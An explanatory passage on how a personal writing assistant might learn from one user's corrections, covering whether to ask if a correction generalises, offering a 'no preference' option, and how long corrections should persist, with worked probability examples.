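Asking how widely a correction applies seems worthwhile even if people answer imperfectly. Suppose there is an even chance that Nora's deletion reflects a general rule, and she will write ten more letters. An assistant that guesses wrongly will make about ten mistakes, so guessing leads to about five on average. If it asks and her answer is right 80% of the time, the average falls to about two, though she has the bother of answering a question. However, she may not have thought about other letters until the assistant asked, and then she will make up a rule on the spot. The assistant should treat her answer as a first attempt and make it easy to change.

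A "no preference" option probably matters more for one user than for a large group of annotators. Random answers from thousands of annotators largely cancel out, but Nora may compare only a handful of drafts, and a forced choice between two she likes equally could shape her letters for months. With so few comparisons, it would also help to ask how strongly she felt, since the size of her edit is a poor guide to that.

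How long a correction should last is the hardest thing to get right. If there is a 5% chance each month that the wish behind a correction has changed, the chance that it still holds after a year is 0.95¹², or 54%. An assistant that then follows the correction as firmly as on the first day will be wrong nearly half the time. But wishes change at different rates. Nora may soon tire of short letters, but she won't want the assistant to go back to misspelling her name. Zhou and colleagues avoid dropping corrections that should last by keeping each rule until the user withdraws or revises it, but she then has to remember rules she may have set long ago. As a compromise, the assistant could ask her about an old correction the next time it would make a difference.
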